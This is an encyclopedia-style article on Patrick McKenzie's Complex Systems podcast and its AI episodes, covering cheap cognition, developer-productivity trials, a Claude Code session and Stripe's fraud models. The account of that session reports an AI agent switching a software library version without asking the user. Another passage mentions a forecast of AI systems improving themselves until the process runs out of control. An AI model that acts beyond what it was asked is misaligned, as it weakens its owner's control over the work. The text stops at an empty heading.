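# Patrick McKenzie's Complex Systems podcast on artificial intelligence

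## The podcast, its host and his view of what AI can do

Complex Systems is a weekly podcast about how institutions, infrastructure and technology work. Its host is Patrick McKenzie, an American writer on finance and software who goes by patio11 online. The show began in July 2024 and had reached 114 episodes by early December 2026. In many episodes McKenzie interviews someone who has built or run the thing they discuss, and in others he reads one of his own essays aloud and adds commentary. AI was a side topic at first, but over the next two years it became a regular subject and McKenzie's estimate of what it can do rose.

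The written transcripts are the best record of the show, but they contain what McKenzie was content to publish, which may differ in wording from what the speakers said. On the show's website he explains that he and his staff turn speech into good written English, partly by hand and partly with AI tools. In *Retrospective on 2024, with Sammy Cottrell*, he said this was about half his work on each episode. The tools are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that read and produce language, including computer code. He also said that they sometimes invent whole paragraphs. Once he forgot to paste in the transcript, and the model made up an episode so plausible that he believed it for several paragraphs.

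McKenzie also adds comments after recording, marked "Patrick notes". He finds that he reflects better offline than while talking, and he often uses the notes to correct himself. In an early episode, he told the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz that he approached the risk of human extinction from a slightly different angle. In the note, he warned readers that he habitually plays down disagreement and that he puts the risk well below Mowshowitz's figure. Where his spoken comments and notes differ, the notes are the better guide to what he believes. McKenzie acknowledges that guests may not share the views in the notes.

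### Background and interests

McKenzie finished a computer science degree with a concentration in AI in 2004, but regards the AI he studied as essentially a different technology from today's. He has run small software companies and worked for the payments company Stripe, which he still advises. He writes Bits about Money, a newsletter on financial infrastructure. In his twenties he spent several years on an internet forum helping strangers in disputes with banks, debt collectors and credit bureaus, and ghostwrote a couple of hundred letters for them, unpaid. Those letters later became his favourite test of an LLM.

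McKenzie's financial interests in AI are mostly indirect. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he said that he does not believe he has direct exposure to the equity of any AI lab. He added in a note that this was not for lack of opportunity or belief, and that his business leaves him more exposed to AI than most technology professionals. The podcast has a closer tie through its producer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which took over that role from the media network Turpentine through acquisitions. a16z is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political committee active on AI policy. Another lead funder is Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a very early Stripe employee. McKenzie discloses all this and reports that a16z has no editorial influence.

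Guests and sponsors have more to gain. Des Traynor discussed AI in customer support, which his company Intercom sells. Philip Kiely explained how to run AI models, which his employer, Baseten, sells as a service. Sponsors have included ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents. (An agent is an LLM set up to take actions in software over many steps.) McKenzie also has a social allegiance to LessWrong, a web forum where people have argued about AI risk for more than fifteen years. He has donated to the nonprofit behind it and jokes that part of his job is "laundering LessWrong into corridors of power". Not every guest favors the industry; Garrison Lovely, a journalist, came on to discuss *Obsolete*, a book that calls for stopping the effort to build human-level AI.

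In the listings of *Complex Systems with Patrick McKenzie (patio11)*, AI sits among payroll, title insurance and gift cards. These are the main episodes that deal with it:

| Date | Guest | Guest's role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Writer on AI, former gambler and trader | Forecasting; AI predictions |
| Jan 2025 | Yatharth | Graduate student and software engineer | McKenzie's career; LLMs and bureaucracy |
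| 24 Jul 2025 | Yoav Tzfati | Teaches non-programmers to code with AI | The craft of software engineering |
| 21 Aug 2025 | Joel Becker | Researcher at METR, an AI evaluator | Whether AI speeds up developers |
| 2025 | Emmett Shear | Co-founder of Twitch and of the AI company Softmax | Extinction risk; the moral status of AI |
| 16 Oct 2025 | Ricki Heicklen | Teaches trading through games | A game McKenzie built with LLMs |
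| 23 Oct 2025 | None | – | Remarks to the Bank of England |
| 3 Jan 2026 | Sammy Cottrell | The show's producer | Review of 2025 |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Des Traynor | Co-founder of Intercom | Customer support |
| 29 Jan 2026 | None | – | A coding session with Claude Code |
| By Feb 2026 | Emily Sands | Stripe | AI in payments |
| 12 Mar 2026 | Philip Kiely | Early employee of Baseten | Running LLMs in practice |
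| Summer 2026 | Garrison Lovely | Journalist and author | AI risk, surveillance, scams |
| 22 Oct 2026 | None | – | Charitable giving and AI wealth |
| 29 Oct 2026 | None | – | Electricity markets and data centres |
| 6 Nov 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | As above | Anthropic's share-sale filing |

### Cheap cognition

Most of what McKenzie argues about AI rests on the economic premise that anyone can now cheaply buy any amount of reading, judging and writing from a machine. He calls this cheap cognition. A user pays by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, gives the model a document and a request, and gets back something that used to take a literate person's attention. McKenzie pictures a machine with a crank. Lovely goes further and describes human-level AI as a machine that makes labour itself, but McKenzie was not persuaded and would say only that the machine produces cognition.

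A single call to a model may return a mediocre judgement, but McKenzie says much of the gain comes from making many calls and arranging how each feeds the next. For example, he had an AI repeatedly play a fantasy role-playing game he wrote, try many of the player's choices, and compare each choice with the game's response. If the player punched a diplomat in the face and the diplomat thanked him for being a reliable trade partner, the AI was to flag a likely bug. At first such flags went to a person, but McKenzie says engineers increasingly send them to a more capable model, which handles some and passes the rest to a human. The whole system can then be intelligent in a way that no single call is, and he thinks almost nobody has grasped how large a change that is.

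The premise requires only that models be good enough for the task and so cheap that nobody has to ration them. This makes it harder to refute than most claims about AI, since showing that a model fails at something hard does not disprove it. It also means that each application needs its own evidence, because whether the model's judgement is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The predictions, 2024 to 2026

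McKenzie and Mowshowitz gave their forecasts for AI at the end of their 2024 conversation. In *Bet on it*, McKenzie compared the models of the day to an undergraduate who makes an undergraduate's mistakes, takes correction well and can turn in a term paper in 300 milliseconds. He thought the next model would still be very impressive even if each tenfold increase in resources now brought a smaller improvement. Mowshowitz's lowest forecast was that AI would be "only internet-big" if it hardly improved from there, because businesses and programmers would need years to put the existing models to use. McKenzie agreed that this was the least impressive reasonable outcome, but added in a note that he meant the internet as a typical newspaper reader rates it, since he himself considers it humanity's greatest work. He also saw a reasonable case that AI was the start of something like the industrial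 revolution, and he offered to bet everything he had, and borrow more, against AI mattering only as much as cryptocurrency.

He would have won that bet. He judged a technology by its effect on daily life, not its market price. Bitcoin traded at $68,000 when they spoke, and he still thought the iPhone had mattered far more. By 2026 AI had changed how programmers work, and students were using it routinely. The forecast about the next models also held up. In his conversation with Lovely, McKenzie said that within the previous two years even very talented undergraduates had stopped routinely writing more persuasive papers than AI. He admitted to Mowshowitz that he had been right to doubt cryptocurrency but wrong to doubt mobile phones.

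Mowshowitz's boldest suggestion was that AI systems as good as human AI researchers might build better AI systems, which would in turn build better ones, until the process ran out of control. Two years later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's registration document for its share sale and concluded that the company's core business plan is to create exactly this loop. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion; McKenzie's notes to their November episode on the filing give about $900 billion. The plan shows that a leading company treats the first half of the prediction as its strategy, but not that the process will run out of control. Mowshowitz had also said that AI would "take a bunch of jobs" and that people would find others, but he gave no number or date, so almost any labour market would fit the prediction.

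In *Seeing like an outsider, with Yatharth*, an interview recorded at the end of 2024, McKenzie made a more specific forecast and better explained the mechanism behind it. Many institutions promise a human response to anyone who sends a plausible letter. A bank with a hundred million customers knows roughly how many such letters to expect each year and staffs an office accordingly. County governments do the same for protests against property tax assessments. These arrangements work only because few people can write like a professional. McKenzie estimated that an LLM could write the letter for about a thousandth of what it would cost to hire him, with the same result at the bank. Old defences would not help much. Credit bureaus, for instance, had persuaded Congress to let them discard disputes written from a template, but an LLM can word every letter differently and reply to objections. McKenzie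 expected many more property tax protests in 2025 than in 2022, and soon afterwards a tool that would generate one for five dollars. He said the officials in charge were unaware of what was coming.

McKenzie's own mail supports half of this forecast. By 2026 he had received dozens of messages from people who had asked an LLM to handle a dispute as patio11 would, the latest from someone appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan. The messages are good evidence that people write such letters, but weak evidence of how often the letters succeed, since people whose letters fail have little reason to thank him. He had conceded to Yatharth that he had never rigorously compared a letter in his style with one in a consumer lawyer's. He offered no count for the predicted flood of complaints. A year and a half after the forecast, he still described the flood to Lovely as a possibility,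 saying that an office able to take 1,000 complaints a month might not cope with 100,000.

McKenzie was much more cautious about the pace of progress when he spoke with Yatharth than he later became. He had no strong view on whether LLMs would improve greatly over the next eighteen months, and he found the last fifth of expert writing "really rough" for them. He had also used them less than he had planned to, and took out his first subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, at about this time. In August 2025 he spent most of a month building his game with AI coding tools and called the experience revolutionary. In his remarks to the Bank of England, which he published that October, he said that almost the entire world far underrates AI. The Bank had asked about AI in trading, and he told it that the real issue was much bigger. He had earlier treated a new industrial revolution as one reasonable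 scenario, but by the end of the year, in *2025 in review, with Sammy Cottrell*, he held that we are "minimally, very clearly" in the early stages of one. Hands-on use probably explains much of the shift. His claim about an industrial revolution will take decades to settle, however impressive the tools are now.

### Capabilities denialism and the Turing test

By the summer of 2026 McKenzie was less concerned with forecasting than with people who, in his view, deny what has already happened. This is called "capabilities denialism" in the episode with Lovely. His examples were the beliefs that AI can never be intelligent, that it is a random number generator or a "stochastic parrot" (a device that repeats likely word patterns without understanding), and that it can only make collages of existing art. He called all of these objectively false. He argued that disliking Facebook is a respectable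 opinion, but that someone who cannot accept that it has a billion users has a problem. He attributes some of the denial to dislike of the technology industry and some to inexperience, since people who avoid AI see too little of its output to recognise it.

Lovely agreed that critics often confuse whether AI is good for the world with whether it works. But he pushed back on art, because some people hold that art requires an intention behind it, a view that can't be refuted with a picture. McKenzie then narrowed his claim to say that many people underestimate how well AI makes attractive images. He could have narrowed the claim about intelligence too. He had treated whether AI is intelligent as largely a matter of vocabulary when he spoke with Yatharth, borrowing the linguist Noam Chomsky's question of whether submarines swim. If the answer depends on how a language defines a word, "AI can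 never be intelligent" is not a plain factual error. His case is much stronger against specific predictions that AI will fail.

He did offer a factual test. If LLMs were merely fluent and fooled people by telling them what they wanted to hear, they ought to fail at other intellectually hard work. He said they do not, and his main example was computer programming, where models now write most of the code. He also described a private demonstration, some years earlier, at an AI lab that had meant its model to be good only at English. The model translated that morning's news into Japanese that looked professional to McKenzie, a former translator, though he is not a native speaker and mostly translated from Japanese. The staff said they had not intentionally included any Japanese documents in the training data. The story is good evidence of an ability nobody had planned for, but the model may have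 learned Japanese from its training data rather than working it out from English text, because large collections of web pages contain stray material in other languages.

McKenzie's most sweeping claim was about the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. It was the standard test of machine intelligence when he was a student. He told Lovely that commercial models now win "every time" against an unprepared interviewer, and suggested that even ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, was better than people at seeming human. In a note, he cited the study he considers decisive, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), which tested the much later GPT-4.5. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at once, then picked the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed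 it to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which is newer than ChatGPT 3.5 but had no such instruction, 21% of the time. McKenzie's central claim stands, and Lovely's milder version, that the machine passes for human more often than humans do, is correct. However, "every time" is an exaggeration, and the study does not support the remark about ChatGPT 3.5.

Lovely took the models' success on the test to show that it had never measured general intelligence well. He sympathised with sceptics who suspect a trick, because people have no experience of anything that uses language fluently without also being intelligent. He called the models "spiky", meaning brilliant at some things and very stupid at others. McKenzie wondered what an AI would consider humans to be spiky about, but he did not dispute the description and later used the word himself. He said models do well on tasks that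 have a well-understood standard solution, but were still not much good at telling him whether his game was fun.

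## Writing software with AI models

McKenzie's most detailed evidence for cheap cognition comes from programming. In the January 2026 episode *Claude Code makes several thousand dollars in 30 minutes, with Patrick McKenzie*, he read out and explained a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for listeners who don't program. He chose a job from his own business that he had put off for several years. Technologists he trusts had told him that such tools improved abruptly the previous December, when Claude Code moved to the Opus 4.5 model.

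### Recovering failed payments

McKenzie's newsletter, Bits about Money, has no paywall, but readers support it by paying for memberships. Most pay once a year, usually in January, when some of the card payments fail. A few of those customers mean to stop paying. Other payments fail because a computer involved in the transaction briefly breaks down, and Stripe can fix those by charging the card again later. McKenzie wanted to address the remaining failures, which require the customer to act: the bank has reissued the card, the customer has changed jobs and lost the company card, or the bank's fraud checks keep blocking the charge. If 100 members are due to renew and 92 do, a business owner who has never worked in payments may conclude that the other eight lost interest.

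The remedy is an email with a link that takes the customer straight to a page for entering a new card, with no login. McKenzie says that very few businesses manage this, even among the largest, because executives don't notice the loss and so give the payments team no engineers. He had guessed that building it would take him one to three full days. The work was difficult because four computer systems each held only part of the necessary data. Stripe had records of failed payments, Postmark, an email provider, had records of the emails sent, and Ghost, the platform that publishes the newsletter, had the list of members. McKenzie's own software, which is 14 years old, had to combine this data through the other systems' APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests.

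McKenzie asked Claude to find customers whose payments had failed in the last 30 days and not recovered, leave out anyone who had cancelled on purpose, list the rest on a dashboard, and write a command to email them. Claude could draft the email, and he would put it in his own voice. The only technical name he gave was BamSubscriptions, code that already listed upcoming renewals. Claude had written that feature with him a few weeks earlier and had no memory of it, but it begins each session by reading an orientation file about the project, and it can search the code. It first looked for the wrong filename, which McKenzie calls a beginner's error, then searched more widely and found the right one. In under five minutes it wrote 809 lines across seven files, doing everything at once although he had suggested working in stages.

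The business has no test environment, only real customers, so McKenzie used the dashboard to check the list of names before any email went out. He also limited the damage Claude could do by having it run its code on a rented server with less power than the rest of his business, approving low-risk commands in advance and inspecting others one by one, and withholding any credentials that could move money. He calls Claude a very productive junior engineer who does not act maliciously but whose occasional mistakes have caused him problems.

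Getting customers to the right page was harder. Claude pointed out that Stripe's invoice links already worked without a login, but McKenzie also wanted a link to his own site on Ghost, so that customers could see the request was genuine. He doubted that Ghost allowed this and told Claude to read the documentation. Claude went through old forum posts, bug reports and Ghost's source code, and found a change from October 2024 that let an outside program request a one-time login link. The search took five minutes; McKenzie estimates a person would have needed an hour. When a software library was too new for the server, Claude switched to an older version without asking him.

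The link worked, but it opened on a list of essays instead of the payment page. For about 15 minutes, Claude proposed web addresses based on Ghost's code while McKenzie tried them in a browser. He found a pattern that worked, then had to tell Claude to remove a piece it had wrongly added. Claude had also kept the Ghost credential out of the stored code, as good practice now requires. McKenzie decided that a secure store for such an old system could wait and told Claude to put the credential in with the code, which it did without arguing. McKenzie could judge how much harm a leak would do him, but Claude would probably comply just as readily with an owner who couldn't.

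Before sending any reminders, McKenzie worried that some of the subscriptions might have lapsed in 2024, which would make a reminder rude. Claude read Stripe's documentation and described the usual settings, but McKenzie's account was so old that it had different settings that Claude couldn't see. He pasted in a screenshot, switched the account from three retries to Stripe's newer system, and still asked Claude to check the records. All the failed payments were from the last 15 days.

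McKenzie had recovered about $500 by the time he finished recording, shortly after the emails went out. The "several thousand dollars" in the title was a forecast. He expected the recovered payments to cover his February mortgage payment, and added in a note that this was very plausible but not guaranteed. The 30 minutes exclude the earlier session whose code Claude reused and 15 more minutes he later spent automating the emails. He had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many members would have updated their cards anyway, although he first waited a day for Stripe's new retries to collect what they could. He finished a job in an evening that he had skipped for years. Any estimate of how much time Claude saved him depends on his own guess of one to three days, and by then a randomised trial had given good reason to distrust programmers' guesses about AI.

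### The trial that found a slowdown

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, AI could not improve the result merely by producing more code or splitting the work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7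 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each one to be. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and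 the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to measure each cause separately.

In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* (August 2025), McKenzie was most interested in the gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times. He suggested that it had to do with "flow", a state of absorption in which programmers lose track of time. The recordings offer little support for this, since prompting, waiting and idling are not very absorbing. Becker suspected that typing prompts may take developers out of flow, but said he had no evidence for this. McKenzie also said the start and stop times were recorded automatically, but the main result uses times that the developers reported themselves. They therefore misjudged AI's effect on the total even though they had logged how long each task took. This is an easy mistake to make,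 because nobody sees the same task done both with and without AI.

McKenzie was more convincing when he separated work on existing systems from work on new ones. He was building something new that month and called the speed-up "unreal". A task he had expected to take eight hours took 37 minutes. Becker joked that he now had some reason to doubt McKenzie's self-reports. McKenzie had timestamps for the 37 minutes, but the eight hours was a guess. Becker and colleagues write in their paper that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects.

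McKenzie also said that much of a developer's job is getting other people to accept code. The code has to fit the project's style, and it needs a pull request, which is in effect a memo persuading colleagues to take the change. LLMs are good at imitating style, so he thought they could improve quickly at this. Becker found that plausible but wanted to see it measured. He warned that "style" in these projects includes whether the parts of a program communicate correctly, which affects how well the program works.

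Both men expected the result to become outdated quickly. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, was already struck by how much more capable the models had become since taking part in February. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect in either group. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

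METR thinks its figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. People who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report their time.

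Self-reported gains are much larger. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not worth much. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. AI was probably saving experienced developers time by the end of 2025, but nobody has measured the savings well.

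### Saying what to build

When a model writes the code, people have to say what they want and find out whether they got it. Yoav Tzfati described an extreme case in *How AI reshapes the craft of software engineering, with Yoav Tzfati*. He had taught a three-day course for people who had never programmed, and they did not look at the code. He said basically all of them produced a working web application, including the part that runs on a server. One student, a video producer with a slight phobia of computers, made a program that splits a screenplay into shots and draws a storyboard. McKenzie thought building it would have taken him about two weeks.

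Tzfati compared the arrangement to a software company. The students were the product managers, who decide what to build, and Claude was the junior engineer. He was the senior engineer, and did his work before the course began by preparing a project template to keep Claude from making common mistakes. He asked Claude to describe each software component, had it read the current documentation and list what it had missed, and put that list into the project's instructions. He also told Claude to save versions often, so that a student who preferred yesterday's version could ask for it back. The novices succeeded with a good deal of expert help, though none of it was code they had to read.

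Some students worried that their programs might run up large bills or leak users' data. Tzfati advised them to hire a human engineer to audit any application that became serious. McKenzie had heard of a company that already passed every error message from its own software to an LLM, which looked for the cause and proposed a fix and a test. Engineers then approved the fixes in batches. He expected cautious institutions to take much longer to accept unaudited changes, as they had with cloud computing.

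McKenzie dislikes the term "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined for this way of working, because he thinks it belittles a serious skill. He took up the practice himself that August to build Isekai Game, the fantasy game for Ricki Heicklen's conference. An agent would sometimes go wrong and then make things steadily worse, so McKenzie had it work inside Docker, a tool for creating disposable simulated computers. He could then throw everything away and restart from a version that worked.

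McKenzie had less success with matters of taste. Programmers write comments to explain code to whoever maintains it later, and he found the model's choice of what to comment on "extremely poorly calibrated". He could not put into words what was wrong with the comments, so he could not tell the model what to avoid. Its poor sense of whether the game was fun is a similar problem. An agent can run a program to see whether it crashes, and a model can flag a response that makes no sense, but it has no way to test whether a player is bored. These are one person's impressions of the models of 2025, and later models may do better.

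### Checking what the model wrote

McKenzie had discussed how to instruct models and check their answers with Mowshowitz in June 2025. In another episode that month, he talked with Caleb Fenton about analysing malware, which means working out what someone else's hostile code does. That September, Will Wilson argued for automated testing of the software that companies write themselves. Wilson runs Antithesis, which sells such testing.

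Programmers usually test software by thinking of things that could go wrong and writing a test for each. Wilson told McKenzie, in *Building software that survives contact with reality, with Will Wilson*, that this is like checking an aeroplane by studying the blueprints. Even a simple program can get into more states than anyone could list. Fuzzing instead feeds a program random garbage until it crashes. In property-based testing, the programmer states a general rule, for instance that any number put into a database can be found there afterwards, and a computer tries many ways to break it. Antithesis also runs the program in a simulated world where disks fail and network connections drop at random. The simulation is exactly repeatable, so engineers can replay a one-in-a-billion failure as often as they like.

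A rule such as "never lose data" stays the same however often the code changes, which matters more when models change the code thousands of times a day. Wilson compared AI coding to the offshoring of software in the 1990s, which never grew as much as people expected. He said this was partly because customers could not judge the quality of the software they bought without spending about as much as it would have cost to write. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market. He thinks AI coding will transform prototypes and web applications, but not critical systems unless people find fast ways to check the code without a human. McKenzie broadly agreed, but he would bet on AI coding taking over everywhere, and sooner than many people think.

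Wilson profits if people believe him, and by 2026 Antithesis' *We won, what now?* was presenting verification as the real bottleneck in software development. People with less of a financial interest have noticed the same thing. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, from April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison said that he had not typed about 95% of the code he produced, and that the bottleneck had moved to testing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. In May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. This is what one would expect if code were arriving faster than people could check it, though the data can't prove that AI caused the bugs.

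Someone still has to decide the rules that automated tests check. For example, McKenzie's login link worked and opened a list of essays, which was wrong only because he wanted customers to land somewhere else.

### Coding and engineering

By 2026 McKenzie held that AI had outcompeted people at coding but not at engineering. In his view, businesses employ engineers to raise revenue or cut costs, and code is only a means to that. In the Claude Code session, he wrote almost no code but made what he called management decisions. He expects AI to increase the number of engineers because companies always have more projects than they can staff. People also wrongly predicted that compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, would put programmers out of work.

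Willison's experience supports the claim about coding. By April 2026, he found a ban on typing code practical because telling a model to rename a variable or add a line was faster than doing it himself. Six months earlier, such a ban had seemed crazy to him. He is only one programmer, though, and others may still type much more of their code.

The claim about engineering is harder to test. Willison also described a stricter rule, adopted by StrongDM in 2025, that nobody reads the code either. Engineers who follow it still have to decide what the software should do and check whether it does. In mid-2025 Tzfati told McKenzie that AI would do a very large share of application development entirely by itself within about a year and a half. McKenzie expected it to take longer. StrongDM's rule is a step in that direction, but one company's practice can't show how much application development AI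 now does alone.

The distinction between coding and engineering is also shifting. In January, Claude searched old forum posts and proposed a design for McKenzie, which a compiler can't do. It also made a safer choice about the credential than he did. McKenzie still decided which customers to write to, how long to wait, and how much risk to accept to get paid.

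## AI in payments, customer support, trading and electricity supply

When members' payments failed, McKenzie gave Stripe a day to charge their cards again before he emailed them. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* (April 2025), Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's work on data and machine learning, had explained to him how such retries work. Stripe handled $1.4 trillion of payments in 2024. McKenzie, who advises the company, offered its systems as proof that AI already earns businesses money. Most of those systems are statistical models rather than LLMs. They learn from past transactions to estimate one thing, such as the chance of fraud, in a fraction of a second. They support his view that AI is useful, but are weak evidence for cheap cognition, since they neither read nor write text.

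### How a card payment goes through

A customer who buys something online usually sends the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe, not to the shop. The processor passes a request through its own bank and a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. Each party runs software that can refuse the payment. They decide separately, using different information. The issuing bank may know that the cardholder is on holiday in Florida, while the processor knows how that shop's customers normally behave. They can share little of this because the message between them holds only about as much as a tweet. McKenzie says business owners are amazed to learn that an intermediary can overrule both them and their customer, and often can't find out which one did.

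Stripe's advantage in detecting fraud is that it handles payments for many businesses. When a card is new to a business, Stripe has already seen it elsewhere 92% of the time. Its models use many facts about each payment, such as how often the card has appeared in the last 12 hours. Keeping these counts current across the whole network is hard, and Stripe built software for it with Airbnb. Stripe also sends its fraud scores to some large banks, so that a bank with slight doubts about a payment can approve it if Stripe rates it as safe.

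Businesses can also write their own rules, which are quick to make and easy to explain, but blunt. Many businesses block all foreign cards, which has often stopped McKenzie, who splits his time between Japan and the United States. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, shows a business how many good past payments a proposed rule would have blocked. In early 2025 Radar began combining rules with risk scores, so that a customer who mistypes the card's security code can still get through if everything else looks normal. Sands said this change alone raised the share of payments that succeed by 1.3 percentage points without increasing fraud.

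### Why a seller accepts some fraud

A business can always reduce fraud by refusing more orders, but it will also turn away good customers. Suppose a shop makes a $10 profit on a $100 order. If the order is fraudulent, the shop loses goods that cost it $90 and pays a $15 fee when the real cardholder disputes the charge, a loss of $105. If *p* is the chance of fraud, accepting the order earns 10(1 − *p*) − 105*p* dollars on average, which is positive when *p* is below 10/115, or about 8.7%. Stripe's *How we built it*, an older account of Radar, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, so this shop should refuse an order only if its risk of fraud is more than about 87 times the average.

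The threshold depends a lot on what the business sells. A software company that spends $5 to serve a $100 customer would lose only $20 to a fraudster, so by the same calculation it should accept orders with up to an 83% chance of fraud. Going anywhere near that would be foolish in practice, because a business with too many reversed payments can lose the ability to take cards. Some software companies have other reasons to be strict, such as one that sends email for its customers and has to keep spammers out even if they pay.

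### Card testing

Card testers make tiny purchases, often for less than a dollar, to find out which card numbers work. Some test lists of stolen numbers, because banks cancel cards once they notice the theft. Sands calls this a verification attack. Others guess card numbers, which she calls enumeration. They then use the working cards for large purchases or sell them. Charities are frequent targets because they let donors choose the amount and rarely have much of a fraud department. Sands said the testing itself costs the business little. McKenzie disagreed in a host's note, pointing out that the business pays a fee for each reversed payment and that an attack can be an emergency for a small charity.

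A single fifty-cent payment looks harmless, and card testers hide their payments among those of busy shops, where a surge may only be a flash sale. Stripe therefore estimates how much card testing is happening across its network that day, and which businesses, banks and checkout pages are probably under attack. These estimates determine how suspicious a payment must look before Stripe blocks it. Each extra question at checkout puts off some genuine donors, so Stripe can ask for a postcode or security code only at a charity under attack, and only while the attack lasts. Testers keep changing their methods, so Stripe adds each newly detected attack to its training data and retrains the models.

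When McKenzie sold his own software, he stopped one ring of card testers with a simple rule. Its fake customers all used Hotmail addresses with six random digits, so he gave them the software free and let them think the charge had worked. The ring's list of working cards filled up with dead ones, and the ring soon left him alone. Such a rule works only until the attacker's programmer notices the pattern.

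Sands said card testing on Stripe had fallen by 80% in two years while it rose elsewhere. Stripe can count only the attacks it recognises, and some testers may have moved to other processors, which would help Stripe's customers but not cardholders. Stripe has since built a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, for payments. Sands discussed it with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* (September 2025).

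### Recovering declined payments

Banks also refuse many good payments. According to Sands, more than half of US cardholders have one wrongly declined in a given year. Many of these refusals have vague or temporary causes, and Stripe's models pick out the ones worth trying again. The models can change the retry's timing, route or format. For example, many debit cards work on a second network besides Visa or Mastercard, so a payment that fails on one network may succeed half a second later on the other, without the customer noticing.

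The format matters because banks run old and varied software. The card networks' rules let a processor express the same request in several ways, which should all get the same response, but some banks' systems treat them differently. McKenzie gave the example of a bank in central Japan whose system approves more subscription payments when the processor marks them as recurring in an optional field of the message. Probably nobody at the bank decided that it should. As he understands it, Stripe finds such quirks by varying the format of a small share of retries, without changing their meaning, and comparing how often each version succeeds.

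Stripe makes a similar choice in Europe, where the law often requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap in a banking app. A business may be able to claim one of several legal exemptions, and some banks accept certain exemptions more readily than others. McKenzie calls choosing among them "high-frequency lawyering". Sands said that over a year, Stripe's customers saw 20% fewer identity checks and 8% less fraud.

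Stripe says its retries recovered about $6 billion in 2024, roughly 0.4% of the money it handled. When News Corp Australia moved to Stripe, banks approved 5% more of its payments, and Sands says the publisher kept 10,000 readers it would have lost. Comparing message formats in live traffic is a sound way to find out which works better. The $6 billion is harder to interpret, because some customers would have tried again themselves or used another card.

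LLMs are more useful when a cardholder disputes a charge, because the business then has to argue its case in writing. A junior employee at the bank reads the evidence and decides at least a hundred cases a day. Some banks nearly always side with the customer, so Stripe estimates the odds before a business spends hours on a reply. In April 2025 Stripe was about to release a tool that used an LLM to assemble the evidence, such as records that the customer had used the business's software that month. McKenzie expected it to replace an hour of staff time with five seconds and a few tokens, which is cheap cognition in his sense. Sands gave no figures on how often the machine-written cases win. If every business starts contesting every dispute, the employee at the bank will have far more to read.

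### Agents that shop

By April 2025 Sands could ask Perplexity, an AI search service, to find and buy a child's raincoat for under $30. Stripe's software creates a virtual card for such a purchase, much as a food-delivery app gives its driver a card that works once, at one restaurant, for the price of the meal. The agent never has access to the customer's real card. Although the agent could still buy the wrong raincoat, McKenzie pointed out that the virtual card also limits the damage if the model makes a mistake, since a $30 card cannot pay for a $400,000 fire truck.

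Thousands of businesses were downloading Stripe's toolkit for agents every week, Sands said, but she did not say how much agents were buying. By October, Latent Space's *The Agents Economy Backbone* was presenting Stripe as the foundation of an economy of agents. Des Traynor of Intercom was more restrained in *Your support rep is also trapped in this call* (January 2026), telling McKenzie that people still used AI mainly to ask questions, and that an assistant that books the restaurant, pays the bill and calls the car was one or two years away. Shopping by agents is possible, but there is little evidence that it has become common.

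### Customer support

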